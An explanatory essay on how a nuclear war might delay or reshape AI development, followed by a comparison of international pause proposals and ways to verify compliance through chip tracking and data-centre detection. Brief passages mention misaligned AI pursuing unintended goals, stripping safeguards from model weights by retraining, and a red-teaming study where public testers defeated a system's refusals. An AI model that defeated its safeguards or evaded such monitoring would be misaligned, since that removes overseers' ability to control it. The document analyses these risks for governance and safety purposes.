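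Hiroshima shows how quickly people can rebuild. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in 1945 and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Within days, a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were running. The population returned to its earlier level within about ten years. But Hiroshima could get food, materials and workers from the rest of Japan, and Japan later received American aid. After a large nuclear war, many cities would need help at once, and few places could provide it. Rome recovered much more slowly after the western empire collapsed, and its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

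The strongest reason for optimism is that some countries might keep their industry. Australia, Brazil and South Africa have mines, steelworks, power stations and universities. If they could feed themselves and keep order, they would not have to repeat the Industrial Revolution, but they would still have to build an advanced chip industry, which none of them has.

### Coal, lost skills and customers for chips

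Early industrial societies ran on coal dug from near the surface. Much of that coal is gone, and what remains often takes modern machinery to reach. A Happier World warns that 80 million people without accessible coal would find it extremely hard to industrialise. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, is more hopeful. He discusses how to recover without much coal or oil in an interview featured in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*. Survivors could make charcoal from wood, generate power from wind and rivers, and melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore.

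These substitutes would work, but on a small scale at first. When researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator, it produced about 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, a little over half of annual US energy use per person. A few such windmills could run a town's lights and workshops, but a chip factory would need far more power and could not tolerate frequent outages. A lack of coal and oil would therefore probably slow recovery rather than prevent it.

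Lost skills might be harder to replace. People stopped making Roman concrete for more than a thousand years. The Pantheon was still standing, but later builders couldn't learn how to make the concrete by looking at it. Modern survivors would have written instructions, which would help a great deal with medicine or electric motors but less with chipmaking, where much of the skill is unwritten. An engineer who was 30 when the war began would be 80 fifty years later. If nobody had built a working factory by then, the next generation would have to learn mostly from documents and machines that no longer worked.

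A chip industry also needs many customers. A leading chip factory cost $5 billion in 2010, which is about 60 cents for each of today's roughly 8 billion people but more than $60 for each of 80 million survivors. The survivors would also need factories for lithography machines, chemicals and pure silicon. Few people would buy electronics while food was scarce, and each factory would go out of date within years. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that certain kinds of complexity can make a society fragile enough to risk collapse. Chipmaking has this weakness to an unusual degree because its hardest steps depend on so few suppliers.

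Population would be a much smaller problem after the famine that Xia and colleagues describe. About 1.7 billion people would survive, more than the combined population of the United States, western Europe and Japan in the 1970s, when those countries were building the early chip industry. The difficulty would be making enough of the survivors sufficiently rich, safe and connected to trade with each other.

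AI research could also restart before anyone made chips as good as today's. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the current boom in AI, on two graphics cards made for video games. A society that could make chips of that quality and still had copies of today's research papers could do useful AI work straight away, because it would already know which methods were worth trying. It would need many more chips to build anything like a current frontier system.

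### Decades, centuries or never

Forecasts of recovery often measure different things. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that researchers rarely define recovery, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once its technology could again cause its collapse. A society with nuclear weapons and 1950s industry could meet that definition and still be decades away from making a graphics card. An estimate of how long industry would take to recover is therefore a minimum for AI.

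If several industrial countries survived, the delay might last decades. South Korea was in ruins when the Korean War ended in 1953, and thirty years later Samsung was developing its own memory chips. But South Korea could borrow money, license foreign designs, buy foreign machines and sell to rich customers. Survivors who had to make all the machines themselves would probably take longer, so 30 to 100 years seems a reasonable guess. If 99% of people died and industry stopped everywhere, A Happier World's summary of MacAskill puts the delay at centuries.

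The delay would be longest if people lost farming as well as industry. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides recovery into three stages, from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to a pre-industrial society, and then to an industrial one. It describes its estimates as very rough. Rodriguez starts from the roughly 10,000 years that people took to get from farming to industry, and guesses that survivors with books and tools would be 3 to 90 times faster. So she estimates that recovery would take about 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. She published the work as an unfinished draft, warned that parts of it were probably wrong, and said she had since come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

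Very little evidence supports any of these numbers. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so nobody can tell whether it was nearly inevitable or very unlikely. No known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population, and the societies that collapsed had neighbours that survived. The range from decades to millennia mostly reflects different assumptions about whether industry survives somewhere.

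A war that delayed AI by centuries could still lead to much the same kind of future. Seth Baum and colleagues describe four paths for civilisation in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019). It could stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change radically through a new technology such as advanced AI, or spread beyond Earth. One path can lead into another. Survivors of a nuclear war might remain farmers until a natural disaster killed them, or rebuild industry and then destroy it in another war, leaving even less coal within easy reach for the next attempt. They might also recover fully and build transformative AI.

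Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but possible. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he said the more important question was which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems could be much worse than today's, and the people who rebuilt AI would live under them.

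## Would AI built after a nuclear war be more dangerous?

AI built after a nuclear war would probably be more dangerous, though the evidence is thin and most of it comes from far smaller wars. The makers of a powerful AI might fail to control it because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend, or they might control it and use it to dominate everyone else. A war could lower one of these dangers and raise the other. For example, if only one country could still build advanced AI, it would have no rival to race against and could take its time over safety, but nobody could stop it from misusing what it built.

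### Lasting harm without extinction

Beckstead, who drew the distinction between speeding up history and changing its course, applied it to catastrophes in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He argued that nobody understands modern progress well enough to assume that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction and end up roughly where it was already heading. Historians and economists still disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, and he guessed that they would agree even less about what produced democracy and the abolition of slavery. He compared humanity to a sapling whose owner has never grown a tree. If the sapling survives losing 40% of its branches, the owner can't be confident that it will reach its full height.

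His argument needs only a modest chance of lasting damage, because catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than extinction. Suppose that the chance of such a catastrophe is 5% and the chance of extinction is 0.1%. The two threaten the long-run future equally if a catastrophe has a probability q of ruining it, where

0.05 × q = 0.001, so q = 2%.

These numbers are invented. Beckstead gave no figures, but he thought a full recovery was significantly more likely than not. He made a possible exception for AI itself, where he thought extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

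AI was one of his examples of a mistake that nobody could undo. He thought superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less capable scientists built it in a violent world, under an authoritarian government, than if very capable scientists built it in an open society.

A war could plausibly bring about those conditions. Armed forces would probably have first claim on the surviving chips, and outsiders couldn't criticise their AI projects if these were secret. Many of the few AI safety researchers work in or near San Francisco and London, which might be attacked. A government with too few trained staff to run farms, hospitals and railways might hand the work to poorly tested AI systems, and one that expected another attack might do the same with its defences. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to war, predicts in a footnote that the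 surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, and would rush to build powerful AI with less care, but it offers no evidence for this.

A small nuclear war could have some of these effects too. *Appendix*, a set of rough notes on nuclear risk, suggests that an exchange between India and Pakistan might make states less willing to cooperate on AI, but its author was unsure whether such a war would make the long-run future better or worse. A distant exchange would hardly delay AI, so the same companies would build it at about the same time. Politics could therefore become harsher without safety researchers getting more time.

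### Could the survivors be more careful?

People who had lived through a nuclear war might be much more afraid of dangerous technology and want strict controls on AI. Beckstead doubted that fear of one danger makes people careful about another. The 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people, and campaigners still cite it when they call for better preparation against pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A commenter on the GiveWell essay objected that a nuclear war, unlike the flu, would come from a failure of cooperation between states, so people might learn a more general lesson from it. Beckstead replied that such failures had helped cause many devastating wars, which had not made states much better at cooperating on climate change.

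The lesson survivors draw about AI might depend on how the war started. If a country that was behind in AI attacked to stop its rival from pulling too far ahead, survivors would probably see AI as a cause of the war. They might conclude that nobody should build it, or that they had to build it first. A war that began with a false alarm from an early-warning radar would give them less reason to think about AI.

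A long delay could also give people more time to understand AI before it became very powerful. Beckstead countered that preparing for a technology decades in advance is hard, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more. That argument was stronger in 2015 than it is in 2026, because researchers can now experiment on capable systems. If chip production stopped for ten years, they could keep studying existing models while nobody could build much larger ones. But they would need reliable electricity, and a government willing to pay for their work while people were hungry.

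Extra time also helps only if institutions recover faster than technology. Beckstead saw no reason to expect that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress. The Black Death is a possible counterexample. It killed 30–60% of Europe's people, and in western Europe the surviving peasants gained higher wages and more freedom from their lords. In much of eastern Europe, though, landlords tightened their control over peasants in the following centuries. The plague also left fields and buildings intact, so each survivor had more land to farm. After a nuclear winter, each survivor might have less food, even with fewer people to feed.

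### What war does to cooperation

The best data on how war changes people's behaviour come from *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), which reanalysed the original data from 16 studies of wars in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal. Most of the studies compared people who had suffered more violence with people in the same society who had suffered less. Some used surveys about voting or community work. Others used games with real rewards, such as one where a player decides how much of a sum to share with an anonymous person who has no say.

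People who had suffered more violence tended to cooperate more, even many years later. In Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002, people from households directly affected by the violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. Across all the studies, exposure to violence raised a combined measure of cooperation by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

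The benefit went mostly to people's own groups. In the games, exposure to violence raised cooperative behaviour towards people from the same village, school class or ethnic group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to the 60th percentile. Towards outsiders, the increase was 0.04, which is too small to tell apart from no effect and is based on only four estimates. Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had experienced more violence shared more with their teammates but not with their opponents. They were also more likely to get a yellow or red card. In Tajikistan, where neighbours often fought each other during the civil war, people who had suffered more violence later trusted others from their own village less.

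If countries behave like these groups, people in a country that had been attacked might work together well to rebuild, but they would not become more willing to cooperate with a rival state, which an international agreement on AI requires. Strong national feeling could make things worse if it discouraged scientists from objecting to a rushed government project.

However, applying findings about villages to whole countries is reasoning by analogy. Bauer and colleagues point out that comparing people within one society can't show how a war changed the society as a whole. Violence also wasn't randomly assigned, so people who suffered more may have already differed in other ways. The wars studied were much smaller than a nuclear war between great powers, and some of the countries had outside help. British and United Nations troops helped end the war in Sierra Leone, but after a nuclear war there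 might be no outside troops available.

### New institutions after 1945

A terrible war can lead states to create institutions they would not have accepted before. Delegates from fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, and the first resolution of its General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons. But an American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, soon failed, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. At the peak of the Cold War the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to figures quoted in *Appendix*.

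*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology, describes the start of the nuclear age as a time when political options briefly widened. Support for international control then fell because of Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. If a nuclear war had a similar effect, states might accept strict controls on AI for only a few years, which governments would spend dealing with hunger and ruined cities. After a severe war, transformative AI could also be decades away, so any agreement would have to last long after most people had forgotten the war.

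Western Europe did much better. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to prevent France and Germany from preparing for another war against each other. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, ten years after Germany's surrender. Over the same period the United States and the Soviet Union, which had fought on the same side, became enemies. So a country's alliances during a war don't reliably predict which countries it will trust ten years later.

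But western Europe also had American money and troops, and a shared fear of the Soviet Union. After a nuclear war between great powers, there might be no rich country left to provide similar support. The founders of the United Nations also signed the Charter before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The years after 1945 show that the same war can lead to both new institutions and an arms race, but not how likely either would be after a nuclear war.

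### Who would be left to build AI?

War usually increases a government's power over its citizens, but the effect doesn't always last. The United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, yet it held a presidential election in 1944 and remained a democracy. After the First World War, Britain, Germany and the United States gave many or all women the vote, while several of Europe's new democracies became dictatorships within twenty years. After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan became stable democracies under occupation by the United States and its allies, while the Soviet Union imposed communist rule on much of eastern Europe. In these cases, the winner's politics seem to have mattered more than the war itself.

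In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) challenges Beckstead and MacAskill's claim that a nuclear war would harm democracy in particular. Such a war would devastate Russia and China as well as the United States and Europe. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and perhaps South Africa. They are far from likely targets, the sea would keep their coasts warmer, and several grow more food than they need. They are also unusually democratic. OscarD, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, got part of this list by asking AI chatbots, but also cites a study that ranks Australia and New Zealand among the island countries most likely to cope with a nuclear winter.

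That argument is about the worst wars, after which nobody could build advanced AI for a long time. After a less severe war, the next builder would probably be whichever country still had a chip industry or could rebuild one soonest. If the United States and Russia destroyed each other but East Asia escaped, China could take the lead. If the United States and China fought and Europe escaped, ASML would still make lithography machines in a democratic country. Australia would matter much less in either case, even if its democracy survived well.

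Suppose instead that small, isolated societies had to rebuild from almost nothing. OscarD asked Claude, an AI model, to score 74 historical civilisations and concluded that democracy had arisen independently about four times. If each isolated society therefore had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming democratic, the chance of at least one democracy among 30 such societies would be

1 − (70/74)³⁰ ≈ 81%.

OscarD calls this evidence weak, and one democracy among thirty societies might not be the one that builds AI. OscarD expects democracies to have an advantage because inclusive political institutions support long-run growth, and because people might remember the value of democracy for a few hundred years. But the Soviet Union industrialised quickly under a dictatorship and became the second country to build an atomic bomb.

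Guesses about people's wider values differ even more. Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers fully, then estimate how many would end up with values worse than, similar to or better than those before the collapse.

| Who answered | Worse | Similar | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
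| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Jack_S | 45 | not used | 55 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |

Four people gave their personal guesses in an online discussion. Jack_S thought survivors would keep some moral progress and could build on it, but also saw a case that today's values are unusually good and unlikely to arise again. Manheim suspected that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99% of people died, though he expected a damaging collapse of social norms.

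Worse values would matter even if they did not make extinction more likely. Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, which it calls Surviving, from the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, which it calls Flourishing. The future's expected value is the product of the two. If Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is 50% of the value of the best possible future, a fall in Flourishing to 40% would do as much harm as a fall in Surviving to 72%, because either one would reduce the product from 45% to 36%.

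### If trained models survived

Aldred asked about values in the very long run, so a world whose values got worse for a few centuries and then recovered would count as "similar". In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger pointed out that people might build AGI before their values recovered, and so make the worse values permanent. The order in which politics and AI development recovered would then matter a great deal.

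Whether superintelligence arrived before courts and elections recovered could depend on whether trained models survived the war. Suppose a war in 2030 stops chip production for four years, but one government keeps copies of models that can do most AI research themselves. It might build superintelligence by 2040, with the same generals in charge and the emergency laws still in force. A country that had to start again from textbooks and old graphics cards might not build it until 2110. Nobody from the wartime government would still be in power, and the country would have had eighty years to restore its courts and elections, though it might equally have spent them under a dictatorship.

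Surviving models could also make AI development safer. New engineers could learn from them and use them to understand published safety research after many of the researchers had died. People could also study the models themselves while chips were scarce. However, a desperate government would be tempted to use them immediately, and anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

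The danger would also depend on who had the copies. Countries that restarted from publicly released models would begin at about the same level and might race each other again. But if a single copy of a more capable, secret model survived on a military server, the government that held it might be further ahead of the rest of the world than any AI company is today. That government would have little reason to hurry, and the other survivors would have few ways to make it share power.

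## What would an international pause forbid, and when would it end?

States that wanted to pause AI development would have to agree on which work to ban, who could grant exceptions and when the ban would end. Two detailed proposals differ widely on these points. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would stop frontier development until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, would slow development and pause it partway through. Otherwise, AI could keep improving under a limit that the United States and China raised together.

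### A ban on large training runs

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published their draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to show the training code and data to an international technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods from an approved list. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

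Developers had already passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so no government could stop people from using them. The draft would allow people to keep running these models but not to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a low number because they thought setting the limit too high would be much more dangerous than setting it too low.

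To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find and register every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and to put it in a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would reach the lower limit in

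10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Someone with an unregistered cluster could train small models but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so breaking the main ban would be slow.

Companies could keep their registered chips and use them to run existing AI systems. Factories could go on making AI chips under supervision, though the agreement's governing council could cap production to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it withdrew. The council would start with the United States and China and could admit others. It would decide by consensus, so the limits would stay the same if the two disagreed. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council approved.

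The draft treats countries that stay outside the agreement as a serious danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, while countries that joined would get access to chips. Members could also impose sanctions or eventually take direct action to disrupt a dangerous project. Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, much as it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

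Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept all of this at once. They suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Registration could also happen in stages, with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents registered in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give governments time to hide smaller sites.

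### Why limit research as well as compute?

A limit on training compute would not freeze AI at its current level. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers could legally train. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for n years, a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed

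10²⁴ × 3ⁿ FLOP

when the agreement began. After five years that would be 243 times the original limit. The 16-chip threshold would have the same problem. To give the same protection, it would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years.

This projection may be too high because the trend comes from a period when researchers could test their ideas on ever larger computers. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

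The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research too. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

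Nuclear secrecy is a partial precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. Courts have not settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to contain. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

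Another weakness of their draft, which has become more serious since 2025, is that it mainly controls the training of new models. It focuses on training because existing models did not then seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher now expects, governments would also have to monitor what models do while running, which he and his colleagues say would be more invasive and might not be possible.

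### Plan A and its rising ceiling

Plan A is a year-by-year story that recommends what governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to temporarily stop research on more capable AI. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Both countries declare their chips and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other can audit.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, describes its next steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the plan, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train new models from the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on safety. Around 2040, once they are confident that the AIs share human goals, they give the AIs control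 over matters such as nuclear launches, and the AIs then begin building superintelligence.

The plan's dates are flexible. Alexander allows about ten years for the safety work, although the scenario fits it into roughly five. He also says superintelligence follows so soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that he wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Under the plan, the economy would grow enormously along the way, which Alexander calls a "pleasant fantasy". The promised growth is partly why the plan's supporters don't see it as a way to hold back technology.

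Other countries could join and would get access to the AI, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth, but little formal power. The plan is vague even about how the two main powers would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in.

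*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by threats. Each country could cripple the other's AI industry, so its leaders would want to know what steps would come before anyone used that power. A Plan A author replied that even an agreement that didn't set out those steps would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. The MIRI draft does have a formal procedure, but it wouldn't make the two countries agree either. If China would not vote to ban the new method, the United States could block it only for as long as the existing rules allowed.

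The same critique objects to Plan A's ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. People would have to use advanced AI in monitored data centres, where governments might be able to read almost everything they asked it. The author who replied said the plan would still work reasonably well if it dropped this ban and had stronger privacy rules.

### Should researchers publish their discoveries?

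Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms, but it would make companies publish their methods. A company would gain less from a discovery that its competitors could copy immediately, and outsiders could warn about dangerous techniques. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing methods because people could learn which ones were frightening and stop using them.

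One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants almost the opposite. He would require researchers to get security clearances and make sharing advanced methods a serious crime. He fears someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that people can build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about such an algorithm, each could run it secretly, and neither could be sure the other wasn't. One of the plan's authors added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

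Much of this dispute depends on whether new algorithms would still need large data centres. A commenter defending Plan A thinks that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress would. That can be true even though researchers develop many ideas on very few chips, because those ideas may bring large gains only in a huge training run. Publishing such an idea would do little for people without a large data centre. But if the method for a new kind of AI that needed little compute became public, nobody could take it back. Nobody has good evidence about how efficient undiscovered methods might be.

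Publication alone would also not slow research enough. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the plan, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. A sceptical commenter imagines a small American safety agency, already busy with complaints about bias and environmental damage, noticing a dangerous technique from India only after European and American companies have copied it. He doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would rather control chips and factories, which are easier to count.

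### Plan S and the case for a longer shutdown

The AI Futures Project also sketched Plan S, which would shut down frontier development and ban research on better algorithms. One of its authors called this a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the project's work, gives two reasons why the team preferred Plan A. A complete stop would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in a more hostile world. A longer stop would also give a secret project more time to succeed.

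Astral Codex Ten adds that better chips and algorithms could eventually let a university train a dangerous model, after which no inspection system would work. Waiting would also leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help prevent. Given these dangers, Alexander thinks a delay of decades is justified but a delay of centuries is not.

A commenter proposed making Plan S harder to reverse by destroying chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would give them time to negotiate a new pause. One of the plan's authors replied that a hidden store of chips would be much more valuable if few other chips existed. Another variant would let research continue but sharply restrict the supply of chips. Its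 proponent thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

People who favour a longer stop also need a reason to think the extra time would help. Plan A uses advanced AI to study safety during its pause, but Plan S would have to rely much more on human researchers and better institutions. The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories expects relations between great powers to improve over a century, as relations between France and Germany have since 1926. If relations worsened instead, countries would resume AI development with less trust than they had before.

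### Four ways to end a pause

Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Most explain only how a country can leave. The lack of an end condition is a bigger problem for AI, because many supporters of a pause want people to build more advanced systems eventually. An AI agreement could end all at once, or its members could raise the compute limit in stages.

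A pause could end on a **fixed date**, as many treaties do. Everyone could tell when the date had arrived, but its arrival wouldn't show that AI had become safer. If companies expected the limits to expire, they could also spend the last years of the pause preparing for much larger training runs, and progress would then jump when the pause ended.

Of the possible conditions for ending a pause, meeting a safety standard comes closest to the pause's purpose, but nobody has agreed on what the standard should be. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including an expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, a years-long record of solving such problems, and a single international development project. Finke warns that if the project needed a particular country to join, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing.

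Tests can also give false confidence. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A country or company that wanted the limits lifted would have a strong reason to choose a test that is easier to pass.

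Governments could vote on whether to continue the pause, or ask a council of experts to decide. The experts might understand the technical risks better, but governments could disagree with them about how to weigh unemployment against a small chance of extinction. If governments kept the decision, they might vote for whatever helped their own AI companies.

Whether a pause ended would also depend on what the agreement required if the United States and China disagreed. Suppose China wanted to continue the pause and the United States did not. Under the MIRI draft, both would have to approve any increase in the limits, so the pause would continue unless the United States withdrew. If the agreement instead had an end date and both had to approve an extension, the pause would end on that date.

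**Evidence of a violation.** Many arms treaties let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its most important interests. An AI agreement could count cheating or an outsider's rapid progress as such an event. But the country that wants to leave judges the evidence itself. In 2023 Russia accused the United States of violating New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and suspended its own participation. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if the evidence is sound, withdrawing could restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

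Finke recommends combining several of these. The signatories, assumed to be China and the NATO countries, would limit training compute for five years. Meanwhile a new organisation would propose safety conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave sooner because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre. Members could then respond before an outsider that had started building a data centre caught up.

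This would let governments begin a pause before they knew exactly what safe development required. But a country that wanted the pause to end could reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline. Finke also assumes that the pause would limit only compute, so algorithms could improve a great deal in five years.

| Proposal | What it bans | What stays allowed | Who decides | What ends it |
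|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that brings superintelligence closer | Existing AI, small models, approved medium-sized runs and research on specific uses | The United States and China, by consensus | Agreement that development has become safe |
| Plan A | Training above a shared capability ceiling, unmonitored data centres and release of advanced weights | Commercial AI under a ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s | Mostly the United States and China, by bargaining | Confidence that AI shares human goals, around 2040 in the scenario |
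| Plan S | Frontier development and research on better algorithms | Less detail than in Plan A | Mainly the United States and China | No settled end, though it might lead into Plan A |
| Finke | Training above a compute limit | Better algorithms and use of existing AI | Signatories, using conditions proposed by a new organisation | Agreed safety conditions, or expiry after five to seven years |

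## Could cheating on a pause be caught in time?

Other countries would probably notice a very large secret AI project, but they could miss a small one for years. Inspectors could start now with site visits, interviews and company records, but most of the technical tools that would make their checks reliable need years of development. Catching a cheat helps only if the other side has time to respond. In a 2026 economic model, this time shrinks during a pause because both sides keep adding chips.

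Most of the proposed rules would require inspectors to count AI chips, find undeclared data centres, confirm what the declared ones were doing, and detect forbidden research. Existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China make developers report on their own systems. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outside checks are still needed.

### Counting chips

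Counting chips could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments could do this immediately if they agreed to let each other's inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location, so inspectors would need less access. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 300 kilometres from the server. This would require new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering.

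New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe following each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They think this is technically possible today, and that governments could halt production as a last resort. A factory for frontier AI chips would at present be too large and complex to build in secret. Phones and laptops would not need tracking. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A mainly covers specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, and that large numbers of ordinary chips are a poor substitute.

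Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

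Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also be unknown. Epoch AI has traced about 15% of the total to specific buildings, using only public sources and looking only for large sites. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is easy to see in satellite images. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They note that this rests on a single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

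Inspectors could also use electricity records, building permits and sales records, but these all reveal less about smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

People working on a secret project might report it. Scher suggests copying an American programme that rewards people who report financial crimes with 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families. These methods need no new technology, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal they were.

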